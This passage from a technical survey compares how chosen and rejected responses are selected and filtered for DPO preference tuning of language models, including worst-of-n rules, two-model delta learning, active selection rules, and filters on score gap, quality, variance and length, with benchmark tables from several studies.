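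Xiao and colleagues also tried rejecting responses at $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$ and found no real difference from rejecting the worst. This is expected because 200 responses rarely include one that far below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the response closest to $\mu-4\sigma$ is the worst one on more than 99 percent of prompts. The datasets that rejected the worst response and the one closest to $\mu-4\sigma$ were therefore nearly identical, yet the models trained on them scored 43.61 and 43.11 percent, so differences of half a point are probably noise.

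### Why the very worst response is a poor choice

Xiao and colleagues compared six datasets that shared the same chosen responses. The dataset with the lowest-scoring rejected responses had the lowest training loss but didn't produce the best model, which they attribute to overfitting. They argue that the score gap between chosen and rejected responses grows with the number of samples until the loss flattens out and little is left to learn.

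Standard DPO does not use the reward model's scores, which the derivation includes in the loss, but the argument can still hold indirectly. If the rejected response is obviously bad, the policy soon learns to separate it from the chosen one, and the pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks toward zero.

Another likely reason the worst of 200 responses makes a poor rejected response is that it shows behavior the policy produces only about once in 200 tries, such as a garbled or abandoned answer. Training the policy to avoid that behavior does little to improve the mediocre answers it usually gives. A rejected response scoring between $\mu-2\sigma$ and $\mu$ is closer to those answers. Using the highest-scoring of the 200 as the chosen response is also risky, because the scorer may have overrated it.

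The training settings may also have contributed. Xiao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for three of the four models, which lets the policy move far from the reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that 0.01 worked best for one 7-billion-parameter model, but that halving it cut the win rate from 16.25 to 12.36 percent. A higher $\beta$ might make extreme pairs less harmful, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test different values on the same model.

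### Is the worst of five a good stand-in?

Generating 200 responses to estimate a mean and a standard deviation takes a lot of compute. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose the simpler rule of rejecting the worst of five random responses and choosing the best of all $n$. They describe the worst of five as an effective proxy for $\mu-2\sigma$.

The worst of five responses lies about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average, closer to $\mu-\sigma$ than to $\mu-2\sigma$. It falls below $\mu-2\sigma$ on only 11 percent of prompts. To reach $\mu-2\sigma$ on average, a developer would need the worst of about 27. The approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, which Xiao and colleagues use in their overfitting argument, would put the worst of five 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, but it is too rough for such a small sample.

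The rule works anyway, probably because the rejected response's exact score matters little. On 86 percent of prompts, the worst of five responses scores between $\mu-2\sigma$ and $\mu$, a range that worked well for rejected responses when the chosen response was the highest-scoring one. With this rule, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct slipped slightly after 100. Results also improved before leveling off when a Skywork reward model replaced ArmoRM.

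The gain over a well-tuned simple method is small. With 400 samples and the rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.3 on Arena-Hard. Selecting the best and worst of five samples gave 48.2 and 35.2, according to earlier results that Xiao and colleagues quote from the researchers who introduced SimPO, a related training method. The gains were therefore 0.9 and 2.1 points, with 80 times as many samples.

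### Positions on a coarse scale

One response is usually closest to any given position when the scores come from a reward model, but many can be equally close when a judge gives whole-number scores. Suppose a judge rates 200 responses from 1 to 5, giving 4 of them a 1, 16 a 2, 60 a 3, 100 a 4 and 20 a 5. The mean is 3.58 and the standard deviation is 0.85.

| Position | Target score | Nearest available score | Responses with that score |
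|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | – | 1 | 4 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 1.88 | 2 | 16 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 2.73 | 3 | 60 |
| $\mu$ | 3.58 | 4 | 100 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 4.43 | 4 | 100 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 5.28 | 5 | 20 |
| Highest | – | 5 | 20 |

The seven positions map to only five scores, so two of the 21 pairs become ties. The target score for $\mu+2\sigma$ is not on the scale. When several responses share a score, the developer gets one of them at random, and at a score of 4 that means a random response from half of all the responses.

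Having few candidates causes a separate problem, even when scores are precise. Among five candidates, no score can be more than two standard deviations from the mean of the five, and a score can be exactly that far only if the other four are tied. Selecting a response at $\mu-2\sigma$ is therefore not useful with five candidates.

Weighted mean scores computed from the judge's probabilities solve the first problem but not the second. Taking the worst response from a small random group avoids both because it only requires ranking the responses, although ties for last place can still occur.

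### How much the chosen response matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that developers should worry more about the chosen response than about the rejected one. Its main theorem describes the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that response $y$ appears as the chosen response for prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two are drawn independently, the best policy is proportional to

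$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO starts from the reference model and raises the probability of responses that appear more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. This result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model being true. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the policy learns to imitate the chosen responses.

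The paper concludes that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. It also notes that changing the rejected responses has little effect if the change affects only responses that are rare among the chosen ones.

The experiments started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, as AIR did. A Skywork reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. One series of datasets kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response. The other kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen response. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

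| Chosen and rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best over worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best over low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best over medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best over high | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High over worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium over worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low over worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Changing the rejected response moved the UltraFeedback result by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. Rejecting the worst response worked best here. This result and that of Xiao and colleagues can both hold, although they seem to contradict each other, because the worst of five responses is not an extreme outlier. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues, who got similar results from rejecting the worst response and rejecting a random one.

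Improving the chosen response also widens the score gap, so this comparison mixes two effects. A second experiment separated them. When two datasets had nearly the same average gap but differed in the quality of the chosen responses, the better responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. When the chosen responses were identical and only the rejected ones changed, a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points. The changes in quality and gap weren't the same size, but quality also had a larger effect per point of reward, adding 2.3 to 4.0 points on the benchmark compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for the gap.

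When the rejected responses come from the policy as it trains, the chosen responses stay fixed, and $\beta$ is small, DPO behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the experiment, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback prompts, and 19.0 and 18.7 percent with Open Assistant prompts.

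### Pairs that need no scores

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on a weak model's answers can improve a stronger model, so the quality of the chosen response isn't a strict ceiling on the quality of the tuned model. They hypothesize that a quality difference within each pair can be enough for preference tuning, even when the chosen response is no better than what the policy already writes.

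One recipe uses two models from the same family. The larger one writes every chosen response and the smaller one every rejected response, so the responses don't need to be scored. Tulu-3-8B-SFT was tuned on these pairs, and its average over 11 benchmarks was compared with the average from tuning on the original Tülu 3 preference data. For that data, much larger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000.

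| Training data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 57.5 on average and 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, so the trained model clearly surpassed the model that generated its chosen responses. Fine-tuning on weak responses usually lowers a model's scores instead. In another experiment, with UltraFeedback pairs from models weaker than Llama 3, DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 64.5, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 56.1.

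The theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* allows the policy to go well past the chosen responses in whatever direction sets them apart from the rejected ones, because a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the ratio between chosen and rejected frequencies to the tenth power. Geng and colleagues showed this effect in a toy experiment. They took a Llama model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headers per answer and trained it on pairs in which the chosen response had three headers and the rejected one had two. Afterward it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a header. Fine-tuning on the three-header responses instead reduced the number to 4.4.

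Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier defined by a list of weights. Training moves the student's weights toward the stronger teacher's and away from the weaker teacher's. If the stronger teacher's weights point even slightly closer to the correct direction than the weaker teacher's, the difference between them points partly in that direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference is noise, but with many weights it is usually almost unrelated to the student's mistakes, so training can help if it stops before the noise outweighs the improvement.

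To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses should be, Geng and colleagues trained a model on responses from each of the 21 possible pairs of Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the gap using GPT-4o's ratings on a five-point scale. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points and then leveled off. Better chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, but further improvement added little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered more, but its largest effects were on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks.

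Two of the pairs left the trained model worse than it was before training. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a smaller model, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own.

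Choosing the larger model's response gives noisy labels, but GPT-4o agreed with them on 80.5 percent of the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. Relabeling those pairs with GPT-4o gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels.

The chosen answer in a pair may not need to be correct. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers, drawn from the same 3,500 problems. Each combination raised the model's score from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent, including pairs in which the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right.

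*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes using the recipe on 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both with their reasoning. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made the Olmo model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it. The developers chose this method partly because few models had openly available reasoning, so a judge would have had little variety to choose from. For a version without long reasoning, they combined these pairs with judge-scored ones and found that the combination worked better than either kind alone.

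### When two models give the answer away

Using the same two models for every prompt has a weakness. Anything that distinguishes their writing also predicts the label, whether or not it has to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put this in a formula. If the model behind the chosen responses uses some feature, such as bullet points, with probability $p_c$, and the other model uses it with probability $p_r$, a classifier that looks only at this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

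$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. If the first uses bullet points in 90 percent of its responses and the second in 30 percent, then picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, finds the chosen response 80 percent of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because they have the same pattern. If a judge instead picks between responses from many models, a model that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the rejected response, so this shortcut becomes less reliable.

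Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an existing judge-scored dataset and replaced its responses with those of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. All six models they trained improved with the original pairs. With the replacements, three got worse and the other three stayed level or improved much less. Other model pairs did little better. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was made for, the original pairs raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the datasets built from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

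Length was one obvious shortcut. Qwen3-4B's response was longer in 82 percent of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55 percent of pairs in the original data. But responses from pairs of OLMo2 models were almost equal in length, and training on them still produced weak models. On mathematics problems, formatting alone separated the chosen from the rejected responses well for one pair of models and perfectly for another. Curci and colleagues didn't retrain without these features, so the evidence that the features caused the poor results is indirect.

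Drawing responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, raised the average score for three of the four trained models. The largest gain over the single-pair average was 1.2 points, and all four models still scored below the results with judge-scored data.

These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose recipe also matched judge-scored data when they trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Curci and colleagues mostly trained models that were smaller or already instruction-tuned, and they used different benchmarks, but nobody has isolated the reason for the conflict. Other reports are also mixed. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from a 7-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter search model lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), Olmo 3's pairs at first made a new model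 less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. That model sends each token to only some of its parts, and DPO worked once the developers switched off the mechanism that balances the load among those parts.

### Selection rules compared on the same prompts

Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of selection rules. They drew every pair from their pool of responses by 30 models to UltraFeedback's prompts. They used each set of pairs to train Tulu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and also to train a separate reward model.

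Some of their rules predict scores instead of having the judge score every response. A group of small neural networks estimates each response's reward, and the disagreement among the networks measures uncertainty. The rule uses these estimates to pick two responses, the judge scores only those two, and the networks learn from the outcome before the next batch. Three of the rules come from earlier research: InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, while Double Thompson sampling (DTS) and MaxMinLCB look for the best responses. The team's own two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for a large gap in reward between the two responses. DRTS makes random guesses at the rewards within the range of uncertainty and picks the responses with the highest and lowest guesses. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, given the estimates.

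The table shows gains over the starting model. The mean covers GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is for the reward model.

| Rule | Responses scored per prompt | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.028 | +0.077 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of 4 and a random other | 4 | −0.001 | +0.072 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | −0.016 | +0.289 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
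| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | +0.047 | +0.316 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.019 | +0.020 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.034 | +0.037 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.017 | +0.027 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.050 | +0.259 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.025 | +0.281 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The four rules that produce large quality gaps between the chosen and rejected responses have much higher mean scores than the others. A high-quality chosen response is not enough on its own. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as intended, but paired them with other good responses, which left little to learn from the contrast.

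UltraFeedback's rule did slightly worse than a random pair, although it requires twice as much scoring. If scores are normally distributed, the average gap between the chosen and rejected responses is about 1.4 standard deviations under UltraFeedback's rule, 1.1 for a random pair, and 4.1 for the best and worst of 30. We would therefore expect the first two rules to give similar results. The worst of 30 lies about two standard deviations below the mean, which is the position that Xiao and colleagues recommend. The match may be a coincidence, because the spread here comes from 30 different models rather than repeated samples of one policy.

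The Qwen pair has the highest mean without any scoring, but its lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, it gained 0.077 on average and DRTS gained 0.083. The reward model trained on the same pairs was by far the worst, and the pairs' advantage mostly disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. They attribute this to the lack of variety in responses from only two models, which fits the findings of Curci and colleagues.

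Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB also beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Both rules still choose from a pool of 30 responses, so they reduce the work of scoring but not of writing responses.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

The same question arises when people supply the labels, since a language model can write thousands of responses for the price of a few expert comparisons. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats it as an experimental design problem, where the task is to choose which pairs from a large pool of unscored responses to show annotators, given a budget of $n$ comparisons.

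They measure a policy by its average reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. Under assumptions that hold only roughly for real language models, the shortfall of the DPO-trained policy from the best possible one is at most

$$\frac{C}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

$C$ is a constant. The matrix $I$ describes how strongly each possible change in the policy's parameters affects its responses, and $\Sigma_D$ describes how much information the selected comparisons provide about each change. The dagger marks an inverse, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the product. The trace is large when the comparisons provide little information about a change that strongly affects the responses. A matching lower bound shows that no other method of learning from the same comparisons could do much better on average.

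Suppose there are two equally important kinds of change. If the comparisons give each a coverage of 0.5, the trace is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. If coverage is 0.9 and 0.1, the trace is 1/0.9 + 1/0.1 ≈ 11.1, so the developer needs nearly three times as many labels for the same guarantee. A comparison between two near-paraphrases adds very little coverage of either kind.

The ideal selection depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues use the reference model instead and prove that this does little harm if it is close to the best policy. In simulations, this substitute did almost as well as the ideal selection. Selecting the responses that the reference model was most likely to write did badly.

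They also tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They selected half or 60 percent of the 160,800 pairs and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on them. At all three sampling temperatures tested, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's more often when the model was trained on these pairs than on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

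This criterion seems to conflict with the results of Melikidze and colleagues, in which InfoMax, which sought the most uncertain pairs, tied for last. But InfoMax reduces uncertainty about which response is better, whether or not the answer would change the policy much, while Han and colleagues weight each comparison by its effect on the final policy. They compared their method with arbitrary selections and earlier design methods, but not with rules that seek a large quality gap. Until someone tests both approaches on the same prompts, the evidence from chat models favors seeking a gap when a judge or reward model can estimate one with little compute. The design method is most useful before any scores exist.

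## Filtering pairs by score gap and quality

A selection rule yields a pair for nearly every prompt, even when the two responses are almost equally good or both are bad. Most developers therefore discard some pairs before training. They may require a minimum score gap or a minimum score for the chosen response, remove ties, limit the difference in length, or keep only prompts whose response scores have a certain spread.

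### The LLM-jp-4 filters

Liu and colleagues used most of these filters in their October 2026 recipe for the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models. They kept a pair only if the best of a prompt's four responses scored above 6 out of 10, the gap was at least 2, and the length ratio was at most 1.5. For safety prompts, they required a best score above 3 out of 5 and a gap of at least 1. They used up to two of the responses tied for last place, so one prompt could yield two pairs.

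The table applies these rules to invented scores. The answers are similar in length unless the table gives their lengths.

| Prompt | Scores | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of mixed quality | 9, 8, 7, 4 | 5 | Kept, 9 over 4 |
| Ties at both ends | 7, 7, 5, 5 | 2 | Kept, a 7 over one or both 5s |
| Easy prompt, every answer good | 10, 10, 9, 9 | 1 | Dropped, gap too small |
| Hard prompt, every answer weak | 6, 4, 3, 1 | 5 | Dropped, best score too low |
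| Best answer 600 tokens, worst 350 | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 4 | Dropped, length ratio of 1.71 |
| Safety prompt | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 1 | Kept, a 4 over the 3 |
| Safety prompt, every answer perfect | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | Dropped, tie |

Filtering removes easy prompts because the policy answers them well every time, and hard prompts because even its best answer isn't good enough to imitate. More prompts become easy as the policy improves. Suppose each response to a prompt has a 70 percent chance of scoring 9, a 25 percent chance of scoring 8 and a 5 percent chance of scoring 7. The chance that at least two responses differ by 2 points is then 18 percent with four responses and 34 percent with eight.

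The pair counts for LLM-jp-4 fit this pattern. On a set of Japanese school mathematics problems, the smaller model yielded 2,251 pairs at low reasoning effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. The larger model yielded 1,328, 750 and 324. More reasoning probably made the four answers more uniformly correct. But Liu and colleagues also excluded pairs with a response over 64,000 tokens, which would mostly affect pairs from high effort.

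Dropping the easy prompts can remove whole types of request from the data. The LLM-jp-4 filters do this to any type on which the policy always scores 9 or 10. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that DPO has no direct signal to promote high-reward responses that are missing from the pairs, so a filter should select for clear preferences and also keep such responses well represented.

The limits for safety data are looser in points but not as a share of the scale. A gap of 1 is 25 percent of the range from 1 to 5, while a gap of 2 is 22 percent of the range from 1 to 10.

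### AIR's tests of gap and quality

In the AIR study, He et al. tested the score gap and the quality of the chosen response separately, using a judge that scored single responses from 0 to 9. For the first test, they sorted pairs by gap into equal-sized groups and trained a model on each. For the second, they grouped pairs by the chosen response's score, with the same distribution of gaps in each group. The table shows how many points the better group gained over the other.

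| Better group | Other group | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2 or 3 | Gap of 1 | 1.29 | 3.35 | 0.2 |
| Gap of 2 or 3 | Gap of 4 or more | 5.42 | 7.42 | 11.8 |
| Chosen score of 8 or 9 | Chosen score of 6 or less | 9.35 | 9.22 | 17.1 |

The same groups performed best when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the scoring. He and colleagues conclude that small score gaps are noisy and that large ones make the task so easy that the policy overfits.

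However, the first test does not separate gap from quality. The scale ends at 9, so a pair with a gap of 4 must have a rejected score of 5 or less, while a pair with a gap of 1 can have a rejected score of 8. Fifteen of the 17 models that supplied responses averaged above 6, so a score of 5 or less usually means an exceptionally poor response. Phi-3-mini averaged 3.59 and probably supplied many of the rejected responses in the wide-gap group. The policy may therefore have learned to avoid that model's style instead of bad answers in general.

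An experiment can't change the gap without also changing the chosen or rejected score, because the gap is the difference between them. For example, three pairs might have chosen and rejected scores of 9 and 7, 9 and 5, and 7 and 5. The first two have the same chosen score, the last two have the same rejected score, and the first and last have the same gap. AIR's second test resembles a comparison of the first and last pairs, so it raised the quality of both responses at once. If training works better when the rejected response is reasonably good, that would explain both large effects in the table. It wouldn't explain why a gap of 2 or 3 beat a gap of 1, which probably reflects labeling errors.

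### A sweep with good chosen responses throughout

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) varied the minimum score gap in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. For each prompt, GPT-4o scored, from 0 to 6, five responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one of its own. To keep the chosen responses good, they required each to score at least 5. They trained the Llama model in three rounds. The table gives the Llama model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o, which was 31.7 percent before training.

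| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rejected score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rates differ by at most 2.4 points, which could be chance because Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once. With about 1 percent of the pairs, the strictest filter did as well as the loosest, which suggests that most of the discarded pairs added little.

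Very poor rejected responses did no visible harm here, although AIR's first test would suggest otherwise. AIR's wide-gap group could include pairs with a mediocre chosen response, such as one scored 6 against a rejected response scored 1. The floor of 5 out of 6 used here excludes such pairs. The two studies also used different models to generate responses. Tsai and colleagues set a minimum gap, so even their loosest setting included wide gaps, while AIR compared separate bands. These runs date from 2024, and GPT-4o both scored the training data and judged the results.

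### How good the chosen response needs to be

In AIR (He et al.), better responses produced a gain of 9.35 points. This seems to conflict with the delta learning hypothesis (Geng et al.) that the difference within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. The starting model can't explain the conflict, because both studies started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT.

The conflict shrinks when quality is measured relative to the policy's own responses, which AIR's judge gave an average score of 6.69. Chosen responses scoring 6 or less were therefore worse than the policy's average response, and those scoring 8 were better. This fits the finding of Geng and colleagues that improving the chosen responses beyond the policy's own level adds little. GPT-4o gave the chosen responses in the original Tülu 3 data an average of 4.44 out of 5 and those from Qwen 2.5 3B an average of 3.98, but the two datasets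 produced about equally good models.

The studies still disagree somewhat, since AIR's group with chosen scores of 8 or 9 also beat the group with a chosen score of exactly 7. But both support setting a minimum chosen score near the policy's own average score.

The gap of about 0.55 at which Geng and colleagues saw results level off is an average over all pairs from two models, not a threshold for single pairs. Suppose 15 percent of pairs have a gap of 2, 40 percent have a gap of 1, 30 percent are ties, and in the remaining 15 percent the supposedly better response scores 1 point lower. The average gap is 0.55, but a filter that required every pair to have a gap of at least 0.55 would remove 45 percent of the data.

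### Choosing prompts by the spread of their scores

He and colleagues also filtered whole prompts. They scored five responses from different models to each prompt, then grouped the prompts by the variance of those scores: at most 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, and above 3. The model trained on the lowest-variance group performed best. It also beat a model trained on prompts that two language models had given top marks for quality, by 2.2 points on average.

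This result partly repeats the gap result. Five whole-number scores with a variance of at most 1.5 span at most 3 points, while five with a variance above 3 span at least 4. The low-variance group therefore excludes the gaps that did badly in the first test, if the pairs come from the same five responses.

Low variance can also be a sign of high quality, because scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated variance from quality by setting aside the third of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest variance and splitting the rest by average score. Their scores measure how closely a response resembles GPT-4o's answer. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates of Llama-3-8B after training with DPO or SimPO.

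| Training prompts | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Low variance, low average | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Low variance, high average | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| All prompts | 18.2% | 17.5% |

Low variance helped little without a high average. With SimPO, the high-average group also performed best when the scores came from a reward model or GPT-4. But when Lee and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO, all four subsets gave results within 0.6 points of each other.

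The LLM-jp-4 filters tend to remove these prompts because every response scores well. Lee and colleagues could use them because UltraFeedback already had labels for the pairs. A developer with only whole-number scores can't tell which of two responses that both score 9 is better, so a finer-grained scorer might make some of these prompts usable.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, reached the opposite conclusion about spread. They sampled $n$ responses from the policy and measured how far a reward model's preferences between them depart from even odds:

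$$\text{PVar} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

Training on prompts with high preference variance produced better models than training on random or low-variance prompts. On UltraFeedback, training on the 10 percent of prompts with the highest variance did better than training on the full dataset.

Guo and colleagues also prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is small if the preference variance under the policy's own implicit rewards is small. This can't fully explain the result, because all implicit rewards are zero at the first step. The variance is therefore zero for every prompt, yet training on labeled pairs still changes the policy.

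The source of the responses better explains the disagreement with AIR. Guo and colleagues' example of a low-variance prompt is "Are you an AI assistant?", to which one model gives much the same answer every time, so there is almost nothing to compare. In AIR, the responses came from different models, so even answers with similar scores could differ in content, and high variance often meant that one model had failed badly.

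Extreme gaps also raise preference variance less than they raise ordinary variance, so a high preference variance requires clear differences in reward but not extreme ones. If four rewards change from 2, 2, 0, 0 to 6, 6, 0, 0, their ordinary variance grows ninefold, but their preference variance rises only from 0.10 to 0.17.

### What the filters add together

He and colleagues also added their changes one at a time, each time training on 14,000 pairs. The averages are on a 100-point scale.

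| Training data | Average | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise scoring, no filters | 40.37 | – |
| Pointwise scoring | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Plus a moderate gap | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Plus high scores | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Plus one response from the policy and one from another model in each pair | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Plus low-variance prompts | 45.68 | 1.07 |

The gap filter added less than half a point because the unfiltered data already had a mix of narrow and wide gaps. A gain that small could easily be chance. The quality floor added about three times as much. The filters overlap, so these figures depend on the order of the steps.

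Filters can also change which models the responses come from. If stronger outside models earn most of the high scores, a quality floor fills the chosen side with their responses and leaves the policy's own on the rejected side. He et al. tested the extreme case, in which every chosen response came from another model and every rejected one from the policy. The trained policy averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, compared with 29.4 after training on a balanced mix and 16.9 before training. Developers should therefore recheck the sources on each side after filtering.

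### Pairs that a model finds difficult

Another kind of filter uses the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model instead of the judge's scores. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, on the theory that models learn more from difficult pairs. This doesn't contradict the case for a moderate score gap, because a pair with a small implicit reward gap can still have a larger gap in the judge's scores.

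They trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on pairs selected from four datasets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat random ones by 0.9 to 1.3 points. This comparison is fairer than one with the full dataset, because on Skywork even a random tenth of the data did better than all of it.

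The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. Qi and colleagues argue that a pair with a gap near zero gets a larger weight in the DPO gradient. But that weight depends on the model being trained, and every pair has the same weight when training starts. They measured the gap with a different model that was already preference-tuned. They also ranked gaps from the most negative upward, so if the measuring model disagrees with at least 10 percent of the labels, the selected tenth contains only pairs that it ranks opposite to their labels, rather than pairs with gaps near zero.

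Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend nearly the reverse. They trained copies of the starting model on half the data and measured the DPO loss on the other half. A high loss means a small or negative implicit reward gap. Removing the half of UltraFeedback with the highest loss raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16 percent over standard DPO. In a test on a smaller dataset, reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs didn't help, so labeling errors weren't the main problem. The best share of pairs to keep rose from 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one.

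The methods differ in which model they use to measure difficulty. Gao and colleagues used copies of the model they wanted to train, so a high loss marks pairs that this model can't easily learn. Qi and colleagues used a different model. They also tested a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues, and it did no better than random selection. But their description of it doesn't match the original, and they kept only 10 percent of the pairs, so the result is weak evidence about which approach is better.

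### Limiting the difference in length

A limit on the length ratio allows a much smaller difference in tokens between short answers than between long ones. With a limit of 1.5, a pair with answers of 30 and 50 tokens fails, while a pair with answers of 1,000 and 1,450 tokens passes.

Such a limit also doesn't remove a consistent preference for length. If the chosen answer is always 1.4 times as long as the rejected one, every pair passes and the policy can still learn to write longer answers. To prevent this, the developer also has to balance the data so that the chosen answer is longer in about half the pairs.

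Tsai and colleagues didn't control for length in their scoring. In their main experiment, the Llama model's average response grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters over three rounds, and a Mistral model's grew from 1,375 to 7,506. They didn't test whether a length filter would have prevented this.

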